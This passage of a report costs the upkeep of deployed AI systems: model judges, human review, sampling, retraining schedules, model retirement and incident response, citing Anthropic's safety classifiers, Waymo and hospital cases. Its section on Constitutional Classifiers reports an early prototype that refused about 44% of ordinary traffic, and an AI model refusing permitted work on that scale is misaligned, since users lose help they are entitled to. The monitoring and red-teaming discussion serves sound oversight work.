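Staff then review the answers the software has flagged, as they do for GOV.UK Chat, and ideally a random sample of all answers. Without the random sample, they would not learn about problems the software misses. The number of flagged answers grows with traffic, but the random sample can stay the same size, because the precision of an estimate depends on how many answers people check and very little on how many the chatbot gives.

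The cost of the last step, responding to alerts, depends on how many there are. Someone has to find out whether each one is real and what caused it, then decide whether to correct a prompt, retrain the model or do nothing.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 1% of the good answers. It then flags about 109 answers a day, of which 9 are seriously wrong. If judging an answer costs 2 cents and having a person review one costs $5, the annual costs are as follows.

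| Activity | 10,000 answers a day | 100,000 answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the answers | $365,000 | $3,650,000 |
| Model judge on every answer | $73,000 | $730,000 |
| Human review of flagged answers | $199,000 | $1,989,000 |
| Weekly human check of 383 random answers | $99,580 | $99,580 |

Most of the money spent reviewing flagged answers goes on false alarms. If a better judge flagged only 0.1% of the good answers, staff would review 19 answers a day instead of 109, and the yearly review cost at the lower volume would fall from $199,000 to about $35,000. Even if that judge cost twice as much as the current one, the deployer would save about $91,000 a year.

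### Automated overhead

The cost of automatic judging, as a share of the cost of running the system, is:

Overhead = share of traffic judged × judging cost per item ÷ serving cost per item

For the chatbot above, judging every answer adds 1 × 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Judging one answer in ten adds 2%. A sample is enough to estimate how often the chatbot goes wrong, but a deployer that wants to block harmful answers before users see them has to screen every answer.

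A cascade reduces the cost of screening everything. A cheap filter checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious items to an expensive one:

Overhead = (cost of cheap filter + share passed on × cost of expensive filter) ÷ serving cost per item

Anthropic has published figures for both designs. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The estimated extra computation was 23.7%, based on the cost per token for a random sample of real queries and assuming an efficient implementation. An earlier prototype, tuned to stop as many attacks as possible, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

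*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a probe screens exchanges and passes some to a separate classifier. The probe is a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. In the paper's example using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. In a month of live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges.

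The figure of about 1% comes from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the new system. The paper gives only relative costs, with the new system at 3.5% of the previous generation's. Since 3.5% of the previous generation's 23.7% is about 0.8%, the two sources roughly agree.

| | Early 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
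| Model used for the cost estimate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of queries |
| Traffic used to measure refusals | 5,000 conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

The fall from 23.7% to 1% overstates the improvement if Opus costs more to run than Sonnet, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. The refusal rates are not directly comparable either. The first version's increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's announcement of that version, *Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it not statistically significant. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals between the two versions, but the drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design, which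 refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the 0.036% refused by an intermediate version that cost eight times as much to run.

Small differences in these rates matter at scale. With a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals and a rate of 0.05% means 500. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each one, they would need about 317 hours a day at the higher rate and 42 at the lower.

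The overhead figures exclude the cost of developing the classifiers. The red-teaming programme for the early prototype paid out $95,000, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the later system. A deployer that rents a closed model usually cannot access its internal calculations, so it has to pay for a separate classifier instead of running a probe. Anthropic's classifiers detect one group of dangers and don't check whether an answer about benefits is correct. A judge that checks correctness also needs the relevant guidance as input, which makes each judgement more expensive.

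### Noticing a fall in accuracy

To measure accuracy, people have to label a sample of answers as right or wrong. The number of labels depends on the size of the fall the deployer wants to detect and how often it will tolerate a mistaken conclusion. For a fall from p₀ to p₁, the usual approximation is:

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645, which limits false alarms to 5% of checks, and z₂ is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in accuracy. With p₀ at 0.95 and p₁ at 0.92, the bracketed term is (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271) ÷ 0.03, or 19.56. Squaring it gives 383 labelled answers. About 19 of them would be wrong if accuracy were still 95%, and the alarm would go off at 27 wrong answers.

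At $5 a label, one check costs $1,915 and a year of weekly checks costs $99,580. That $5 buys seven and a half minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. If each answer needed half an hour from a specialist at $100 an hour, the same programme would cost almost $1 million.

Smaller drops cost much more to detect. Detecting a drop from 95% to 94% takes about 3,100 labels per check, which costs roughly $811,000 a year for weekly checks.

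The calculation also treats 95% as a fixed standard. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish testing whether a system meets a required standard from testing whether it performs worse than before release, in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The second test needs more data because the earlier accuracy is also an estimate. If the samples from before and after release were the same size, each would need about 834 labels, although the deployer can reuse the earlier sample.

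An average can hide a decline that affects only some users. To get the same sensitivity for each of five groups of claimants, a benefits office would need five samples of 383, which would cost $497,900 a year.

More tests also produce more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces 2.6 false alarms a year on average. Twenty such tests would produce 52, and if each took 16 hours to investigate at $40 an hour, they would cost about $33,000 a year. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous tests, though stricter thresholds generally make real problems harder to detect.

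Checking for rare failures requires much larger samples. By the rule in the section on evaluation, a deployer needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At $5 a case, that costs $150,000. A single failure in the sample raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. Even a system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. Few deployers can afford to repeat this every week, so they have to rely more on automatic judges for rare failures. They can measure how many failures a judge misses only by having people label some of the answers it passed.

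### Getting more from fewer labels

Dolin and colleagues propose label-efficient testing, which means choosing statistical methods that reach a reliable conclusion with fewer human labels. They developed it for clinical models that predict diagnoses or risks, where the true outcome may be expensive to establish or take months to appear. They explicitly exclude language models.

Reviewers need fewer labels on average if they check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. Using Abraham Wald's sequential test with the error rates above, the chatbot's reviewers would need an average of about 190 labels in a week when accuracy was still 95%, and about 240 when it had fallen to 92%. If accuracy stayed at 95% all year, labelling would cost around $50,000 instead of $99,580. Some weeks would take more than 383 labels, so the organisation would need reviewers who could work extra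 hours.

Another method is active labelling, in which software selects the cases likely to be most informative, such as those where several models disagree. These cases tend to be harder than usual, so a simple average of the results would make the system look worse than it is. Dolin and colleagues cite work by Li and others on tests that select cases this way and still keep their statistical guarantees.

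Proxies can sometimes stand in for labels. A hospital that wants to know whether patients return within 90 days might use returns within 30 days as an early sign. The proxy can become less accurate over time, so somebody has to keep comparing it with the real outcome.

The deployer can also check for drift before paying for any labels. Software compares recent inputs with those from before release, and people label answers only if the inputs have changed. This detects drift when, for example, a chatbot starts to receive questions from a new group of claimants, but misses it when the questions stay the same and the correct answers change because the government has altered a benefit rule.

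All these methods are based in statistics, but Dolin and colleagues' work is a position paper that lists label scarcity among the open problems and reports no measured saving in money or staff time. The $50,000 above is a calculation, and a real team would also have to pay someone to design and maintain the more complicated test.

### When to check

A calendar-based check happens at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. Less frequent checks cost less but leave problems in place for longer. The delays in this table are calculated assuming that accuracy falls to 92% at a random moment and stays there, and that each check has an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

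| Schedule | Annual cost of labels | Average delay before detection | Extra wrong answers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | $99,580 | 5 days | 1,600 |
| Monthly | $22,980 | 23 days | 6,800 |
| Quarterly | $7,660 | 68 days | 20,500 |

The last column is for the chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day, where a three-point fall in accuracy produces 300 extra wrong answers daily. Moving from weekly to quarterly checks saves about $92,000 in assurance, but users get about 19,000 more wrong answers each time accuracy falls by three points. If a typical wrong answer costs a user $10 in lost money or time, a single fall costs users about $190,000 more, which exceeds the saving.

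Continuous monitoring runs automatic measures on live traffic, so it can reveal a sudden failure within minutes or hours. The overhead formula gives its running cost. Monitoring still needs some human labels, because an automated judge that has become less accurate can make a stable system look worse or hide a real decline.

Event-triggered checks run when something relevant changes, such as the model, a prompt or the law. Labels for six checks a year would cost $11,490. But someone has to know about the change, and a provider may not announce a new model. A deployer could combine six triggered checks with four quarterly ones for $19,150, about a fifth of the cost of weekly checks. Whether this would find problems as quickly as weekly checks depends on how many problems come from changes the deployer can detect.

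*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this approach. Each piece of evidence about a system has an expiry date and a record of the configuration it applies to, including the model, prompts, tools and permissions. When one part changes, only the evidence that depends on it becomes invalid, so the organisation doesn't have to repeat every test. Systems that could do more serious harm are monitored more closely. This could plausibly save money, but only if the organisation records the dependencies correctly, and keeping those records also costs money. Srivastava says none of the components has been empirically validated.

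### Monitoring capabilities instead of uses

An organisation that uses one language model for many tasks could monitor each task separately, at $99,580 a year for each weekly check. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals instead monitor together tasks that share a capability, such as summarising or translating. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare instructions for patients. The model occasionally omits information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the results, it finds that the omissions occur when inputs are long, and one change to how it prepares the text fixes all three tasks.

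Separate weekly checks of three such tasks would need 1,149 labels a week and cost $298,740 a year. A combined check could need as few as 383 labels and cost a third as much, but only if accuracy fell in all three tasks at once. If the tasks have equal traffic and only one falls from 95% to 92%, combined accuracy drops by one point, to 94%. Detecting that drop takes about 3,100 labels, far more than the separate checks need. Combined monitoring is therefore good at finding faults in the shared model but poor at finding faults in a single task's prompt or data.

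Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses to keep their own monitoring and human oversight. For the rest, they suggest that model judges screen often and people review the flagged cases. Their article is a proposal and doesn't measure savings. It leaves organisations to decide which capabilities to monitor, how often, and what result should trigger an alert.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

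Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff to respond to the cars' requests for help, for instance at an unusual road closure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The website Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since loosened the rule. Under the old rule, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 people on duty.

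Waymo's agents respond to requests from the vehicle rather than watching the cars continuously, so their work is more like reviewing flagged answers than randomly checking quality. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so this comes to less than 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

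Many more people are on the payroll than on duty at any one time. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless truck company Aurora describes 12-hour shifts, with staff working four days one week and three the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one post day and night takes four employees. If Waymo used the same pattern, its 70 posts would require 280 employees, or one for every 11 vehicles, before allowing for holidays, sickness, training and supervisors.

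These ratios don't show how much help the cars need. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies in the United States how often their staff intervene, and all of them refused to disclose it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's agents are busy or mostly idle, or whether the company could double its fleet without hiring more of them. Wages are also hard to estimate, because half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas.

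Remote staff can make mistakes too. The senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Companies therefore have to monitor their remote staff as well as the cars. Aurora records every remote assistance session and reviews the recordings, which adds staff time that the ratio of agents to vehicles does not include.

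## What do retraining, model changes and incident response cost?

Computing is often a small part of the cost of changing an AI system. In the worked example below, it accounts for $500 of a $20,000 retraining. When a vendor retires a language model, updating a simple application typically means changing about six lines of code, but the deployer also has to repeat its tests. Failures can cost far more than retraining or replacing a model. Australia's government has agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation over one automated debt scheme, on top of refunds.

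### How drift lowers performance

A model learns a relationship from past data and applies it to new inputs. Covariate drift is a change in those inputs, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input, as when a government raises the income limit for a benefit. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues found that performance worsened over time in 91% of the cases they tested. Researchers have since studied which changes harm performance and when retraining is worth the money.

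Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, changes in the number of two kinds of blood test shifted the data and made predictions worse for several groups, including patients with respiratory disease. When two other hospitals upgraded a third test, the team found no shift. A deployer therefore can't tell from a list of known changes which ones call for retraining.

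Drift also does little harm if it affects cases that nobody asks about. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If studio flat prices change, retraining the agency's price model will hardly improve the answers those customers get.

### What retraining involves

Retraining starts with new data, which staff have to collect, clean and often label. They then train the model, test it, get approval and release it. The hours and rates in this example are invented.

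| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and clean data | 60 hours at $60 | $3,600 |
| Label the data | 2,000 cases at $5 | $10,000 |
| Train the model | Computing | $500 |
| Test the new model | 500 labels at $5, plus 20 hours at $60 | $3,700 |
| Approve the change | 10 hours at $100 | $1,000 |
| Release it and watch for problems | 20 hours at $60 | $1,200 |
| Total | | $20,000 |

Labels make up $12,500 of the total. Some organisations get them at no extra cost, because the outcome becomes known anyway. A shop that forecasts demand, for instance, soon learns what it sold, so computing is a larger share of its costs.

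Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting models on two sets of retail sales data. For a retailer about the size of Walmart, he estimated that forecasting from daily data with weekly retraining would cost about $750,000 in computing. Training each model only once would cut this to about $250,000. Retraining monthly instead of weekly saved almost 75% with simpler machine-learning models, but sometimes less than 30% with neural networks. Without any retraining, sales forecasts lost less than 5% of their accuracy, and estimates of their uncertainty lost slightly more.

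Demand in both datasets was stable, so these results don't show that a retailer could skip retraining after a shock. The dollar figures are based on a computing price of $3.50 an hour and exclude staff costs. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that less frequent retraining also kept the forecasts stable, which helps anyone who uses them to order stock.

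### How often to retrain

The simplest rule balances the cost of retraining against the loss from an ageing model. Suppose each retraining costs C and restores the model fully, after which the weekly loss grows steadily by d each week. If the organisation retrains every T weeks, the loss rises from zero to dT and averages dT/2. Retraining adds C/T a week, so:

Average weekly cost = C/T + dT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which is where C/T² = d/2. This gives:

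T = √(2C/d)

With C = $20,000 and d = $500, T is √80, or about 9 weeks. The average cost is about $4,470 a week, split equally between retraining and loss.

| Interval | Retraining per week | Loss per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $20,000 | $250 | $20,250 |
| 4 weeks | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 9 weeks | $2,222 | $2,250 | $4,472 |
| 13 weeks | $1,538 | $3,250 | $4,788 |
| 26 weeks | $769 | $6,500 | $7,269 |
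| 52 weeks | $385 | $13,000 | $13,385 |

A rough estimate of d is good enough, because the total cost changes little near the minimum. Retraining every 13 weeks costs 7% more than retraining at the best interval. Even if the estimate of d is four times too high or too low, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and the total cost is 25% above the minimum.

The choice of whose losses to include in d matters more. For a system that gives 70,000 answers a week, where each wrong answer costs a user $10, a d of $500 means accuracy falls by about 0.07 percentage points a week. If the organisation bears only a tenth of that loss and ignores the rest, it will set d at $50 and retrain every 28 weeks.

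The rule fails after a sudden shift. If accuracy drops by three points overnight, the same system gives 2,100 extra wrong answers a week, which cost users $21,000. A $20,000 retraining would pay for itself in under a week, while waiting for the next scheduled one would take four and a half weeks on average and cost users about $94,000. The rule also fails if the loss levels off, or if retraining doesn't restore the model's accuracy. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) points out that a team cannot correct some shifts until it has enough data from the new conditions.

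Retraining also takes time, during which the old model stays in use. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated a system that was scheduled to retrain every 500 steps but needed 520 steps to train and release each model. It could not start retraining until the last run had finished, so it skipped every other scheduled retraining.

### Schedules, drift alarms and cost forecasts

An organisation can retrain on a fixed schedule, when an alarm signals drift, or when a forecast suggests that the benefit will exceed the cost. Dasari compared schedules and alarms in 3,933 simulated runs, using artificial data and real records of network intrusions and loan defaults. Each run capped the number of retrainings, usually at 5, 10 or 20. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a threshold, and the other, ADWIN, used a statistical test for a change in the error rate. The table gives average accuracy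 on artificial data after the drift began, for models that were not updated between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Drift that comes and goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining performed best under sudden and gradual drift because neither alarm triggered retraining effectively. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its allowed retrainings on noise before the drift began. ADWIN triggered retraining too rarely, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift. The alarms outperformed the schedule when conditions kept switching back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant.

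The policy hardly mattered for models that also learned a little from every new case. On the artificial data, they averaged about 77% under every policy, including never retraining. However, this updating needs a label for every case, and Dasari assumed that labels arrive immediately and cost nothing. At $5 each, the labels for one run of 10,000 artificial cases would cost $50,000. The simulations also used a simple linear model, so the result may not hold for large neural networks.

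Other studies favour alarms. In a simulated deployment that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Subasri and colleagues found that updating the Toronto model when the data shifted worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Their alarm monitored the model's outputs, so it did not have to wait for labels. They also didn't limit the number of updates, which removes the main problem alarms had in Dasari's simulations. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) reports that, on artificial data, retraining when an alarm triggered nearly matched daily retraining with 15% as many retrainings. On heartbeat recordings, the same method did much worse than daily retraining because it reacted too weakly or too late when the relationship between the recordings and the diagnoses changed.

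None of these alarms factors in the cost of retraining. On electricity price data, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found that the ADWIN alarm retrained 20 times and reached 72% accuracy, while a version of their cost-aware method retrained 2.4 times on average and reached 68%. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, ADWIN's total cost was 286% above the lowest possible, compared with 8% for the cost-aware method, because its extra accuracy was worth less than the additional retraining cost.

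*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that forecasts how well current and future models will perform, and retrains only when doing so is likely to lower the total cost of retraining and errors. The method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs. On the electricity price dataset, it retrained 2.5 times on average when retraining was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive, while ADWIN, a drift detection method, retrained equally often in both cases. The deployer has to estimate the cost of retraining relative to the cost of errors, but the method still worked well when that estimate was somewhat wrong.

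A deployer without the data for such forecasts can start with the schedule from the formula and also retrain after any large, confirmed shift. Dasari suggests a similar combination but did not test it.

### When a vendor retires the model

A deployer that rents a model doesn't have to retrain it, but it has to switch to another when the vendor withdraws it. For generally available models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice, compared with Anthropic's 60 days. For previews, OpenAI may give as little as two weeks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that Verint, which sells customer-service software, has had to migrate about every 12 months, and that each retirement affects every product built on the model.

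Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured this work by searching GitHub for code changes that moved projects away from retired models. Kim found 3,933 changes that concerned models already shut down. The effort depended on how the application used the model.

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tools | 5 | 63 |
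| Retrieval from documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning means further training a vendor's model on the deployer's own examples, and a deployer has to repeat it when the underlying model is no longer available. In a smaller, hand-checked sample, the last three types needed between 224 and 411 lines of code, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures. Line counts are also a poor guide to hours, since a six-line change may need a week of testing.

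Kim estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the model had shut down. Only 9% of these late migrations came within a week of the shutdown. Checkers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to live software and 45% as planned changes. Together, the 82% and 40% figures suggest that about a third of all migrations repaired something that had already broken.

Open-source projects tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13% of migrations were late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% were late. Moving away from the Assistants API required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged people to plan. For Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the GOV.UK Chat record, 79% of the changes came after the shutdown. Organisations with paying customers may prepare better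 than these projects did.

In 94% of the migrations, developers had to edit the program because they had written the model's name into it instead of keeping it in a settings file, a small example of technical debt. Software that lets an application switch between vendors reduced the size of the change, but developers were no more likely to make it on time. Only 8% of migrations went to a different vendor.

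### Requalifying the replacement

Few of the projects appear to have tested the new model systematically. In Kim's data, 4.5% of developer-written descriptions mention an evaluation or regression suite, a set of tests that check whether a change has made anything worse.

An average score can hide such regressions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared successive OpenAI models between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions and tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Some upgrades raised the overall score by up to 7.3 percentage points, yet up to 8.3% of the items became reliably worse. At that rate, a chatbot with 500 test questions could do worse on about 40 of them after an upgrade that improved its average. Finding out which items got worse requires many attempts at each one. Comparing two models on all 900 items takes 90,000 responses, which would cost $9,000 at 10 cents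 each.

Verint's method costs less but produces less detailed results. The company needed to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Checks on privacy, licensing, price and regional availability left 11 models. Staff removed those that could not produce the required output format, then compared the rest on correctness, response time, style and how often they declined to answer.

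At six minutes an answer, grading all 11 models' answers to the 451 test questions by hand would take about 500 hours. Casey and colleagues instead had three people grade 146 answers together and used the results to measure the errors of several model judges. At the same speed, that grading would take 44 hours of staff time, or about $1,750 at $40 an hour. The team can reuse the grades when it tests other models on the same questions.

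On Verint's own questions, the best judge accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers, but the sample was small, so the plausible range was wide, from 19% to 58%. The team allowed for these errors when it compared the models, which may have led it to reject some suitable ones. It chose two replacements because the cheaper one could not process files.

Rewriting prompts can add to the cost of changing models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, which makes search software for businesses, found failures as it moved between GPT models and built a set of tests for future moves. Verint tried manual and automatic rewrites for one of its replacement models, but none was clearly better than the original prompt. A deployer can therefore save money by testing its existing prompt on the new model first.

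### The parts of incident response

An incident can begin with drift, a model change or a fault that was there from the start. The work falls into six parts.

| Part | Typical work | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Confirming that an alert or complaint reflects a real fault | Wrong answers that look normal |
| Investigation | Finding the cause and the people affected | Late detection or missing logs |
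| Containment | Switching off a feature or handing cases to staff | No working alternative |
| Repair | Correcting the system and requalifying it | Many connected parts |
| Notification | Telling users and regulators | Many people affected, or incomplete reports |
| Legal work | Advice, claims and official inquiries | Many claimants or regulators |

Organisations have often relied on users to detect problems. Davis and colleagues say that maintenance of clinical models has long relied on complaints, which burdens busy clinicians and reduces their trust in the model. Complaints are also unreliable when software fails without showing an error. Kim found such silent failures in 8% of the migrations that people had checked. In one, a breed-identification feature returned "Golden Retriever" every time because the program had converted an error into an answer.

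Late detection makes the investigation more expensive. The chatbot in the section on monitoring gives 10,000 answers a day. If its accuracy falls to 92% and staff detect this after five days, they have 50,000 answers to search for affected users. If they detect it after 68 days, the average delay with quarterly checks, they have 680,000. If the same model judge screens these answers and staff review the ones it flags, the search costs about $21,000 after five days and $290,000 after 68. The difference is almost three times the $92,000 a year that the deployer would save by checking quarterly instead of weekly.

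### Three cases with official figures

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812.02 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The total included C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. It doesn't include the time Air Canada's staff spent on the case, which could easily have cost more, and it covers only the passenger who brought the claim.

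The driverless car company Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties for poor reporting of a crash. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise's early reports to regulators left out the dragging. The company paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These penalties exclude compensation to the pedestrian, the cost of the investigation and the business Cruise lost when it stopped operating.

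Australia's Robodebt scheme, a rule-based system that did not use machine learning, shows costs on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019 it spread people's annual income evenly across the year, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and demanded repayment of benefits where the two differed. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

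| Item | Amount | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money wrongly collected | About A$751 million | Refund |
| Settlement of 2020, including legal costs | A$112 million | Mainly compensation |
| Further settlement agreed in 2025 | A$475 million | Compensation |
| Running the 2025 settlement | Up to A$60 million | Response |
| Claimants' legal costs in 2025 | Up to A$13.5 million | Response |
| Royal Commission, a public inquiry | A$30 million budgeted | Response |

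The refunds returned money that the government should never have taken, so they are not a cost of response. The last three items come to A$103.5 million, or about 15% of the total without refunds. The true share is higher, because the table omits the cost of the public servants who identified the debts, paid the refunds and answered the inquiry's questions. Robodebt applied the same wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a typical AI incident. However, a machine-learning system could repeat an error just as widely.

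### What surveys of incident costs measure

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report* is a common source for the average cost of an incident. In the 2025 edition, the average breach cost $4.44 million. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM paid for the research and analysed the results.

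| Part of the average | Cost |
|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | $1.38 million |
| Response after the breach | $1.20 million |
| Notification | $0.39 million |

Lost business accounts for 31% of the total and isn't incident response. The third row also combines response costs, such as help desks and legal work, with harm, such as regulatory fines and customer discounts. Response alone therefore costs less than $3.06 million, but the published categories don't show how much less.

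Most of these breaches did not involve a failure of AI. Only 13% of the organisations, about 78 of the 600, reported a breach of an AI model or application. The report also states that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without approval) than at those with little or none. Shadow AI may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that lose track of their AI tools may also have weak security in other ways. IBM sells security and AI governance products, so it benefits if readers attribute the difference to poor AI governance.

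The organisations were not a random sample, and the survey excludes very small and very large breaches. It also covers only the loss or exposure of data, so it would not include the New York chatbot's illegal advice about tips or a model that gradually became less accurate.

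## What have hospitals found when they keep AI systems running?

Hospitals have documented a lot of extra work after launching AI systems but have rarely calculated its cost. At one American health system, professional coders spent 598 hours checking the diagnoses in clinic notes. In three Taiwanese hospitals, nurses still edited most of the drafts a language model wrote for them, though the drafts saved them time overall.

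Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, reviewed 15 reports on 12 deployments of AI that hospitals use for everyday tasks such as writing notes, scheduling staff and answering questions. The reports describe work that people did after launch for all 12 deployments, but they put a value on staff time for only one, in Taiwan, and give any information about spending for only two. Wang and Wang looked for reports that describe such work, so their review can't show how common it is.

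### Checking and correcting drafts

Several of the systems are ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinician's note. At UCI Health in California, researchers examined 200 consultations and counted 1,804 word-level edits to the drafts, or about nine per consultation. Clinicians said they were fixing transcription errors, omissions and statements that sounded too certain, or adding wording that billing rules required. The researchers did not time the edits. Even a quick correction, such as changing "left" to "right", requires the clinician to read the note and notice the mistake.

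A 12-month German study is a counterexample. It compared eye doctors who used an AI writing aid with others who didn't, while senior doctors kept reviewing the documents. Wang and Wang report that the AI users wrote more efficiently, with no significant difference between the groups in how revisions changed over time. The study did not assign doctors at random, and it could have missed a small increase in revisions. Still, where senior doctors already review their colleagues' documents, reviewing AI drafts may add little or no cost.

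The type of software affects who does the work. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, found that in England, scribes built into the health record offered greater long-term benefits than stand-alone ones but took significant effort to introduce. Staff had to develop and validate templates for the built-in scribes. Users of stand-alone scribes could start sooner but had to copy text into the record by hand. If copying takes a minute per consultation, it would take staff at a clinic with 500 consultations a week over eight hours.

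### Time saved and time spent in Taiwan

The most detailed cost figures come from three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospitals added Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to their nursing software in October 2024. The model drafts a handover note, which briefs the next shift on a patient, and a nurse reviews, edits and confirms it. The average time per note fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, including the nurse's review.

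Chen and colleagues estimate that using the model saved 474 to 981 hours a month. At $10 an hour, that time was worth $4,740 to $9,810, while the model cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to use. They don't count the value of the time as a cash saving.

The true saving may be larger. The estimate multiplies the minutes saved by the number of patients, about 22,000 a month, but nurses write several notes during a patient's stay. The logs contain about 107,000 notes for October. The study's statistical model estimates a saving of 63 seconds a note, which would come to almost 1,900 hours that month.

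The logs also show that nurses spent an average of one to two minutes reviewing, editing and confirming each note in October, or about 3,000 hours in total. Nurses edited 51% to 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month.

| October 2024, all three hospitals | Hours | Value at $10 an hour, or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | | $1,871 |
| Reviewing, editing and confirming drafts | About 3,000 | About $30,000 |
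| Time saved, published estimate | 474 to 961 | $4,740 to $9,610 |
| Time saved, at 63 seconds a note | About 1,900 | About $19,000 |

The time nurses spent checking was worth about 16 times the AI bill. Checking replaced the longer job of writing notes from scratch, so it is not an added cost, and the savings in the table already account for it. But a manager who looked only at the bill would miss most of what the new process costs.

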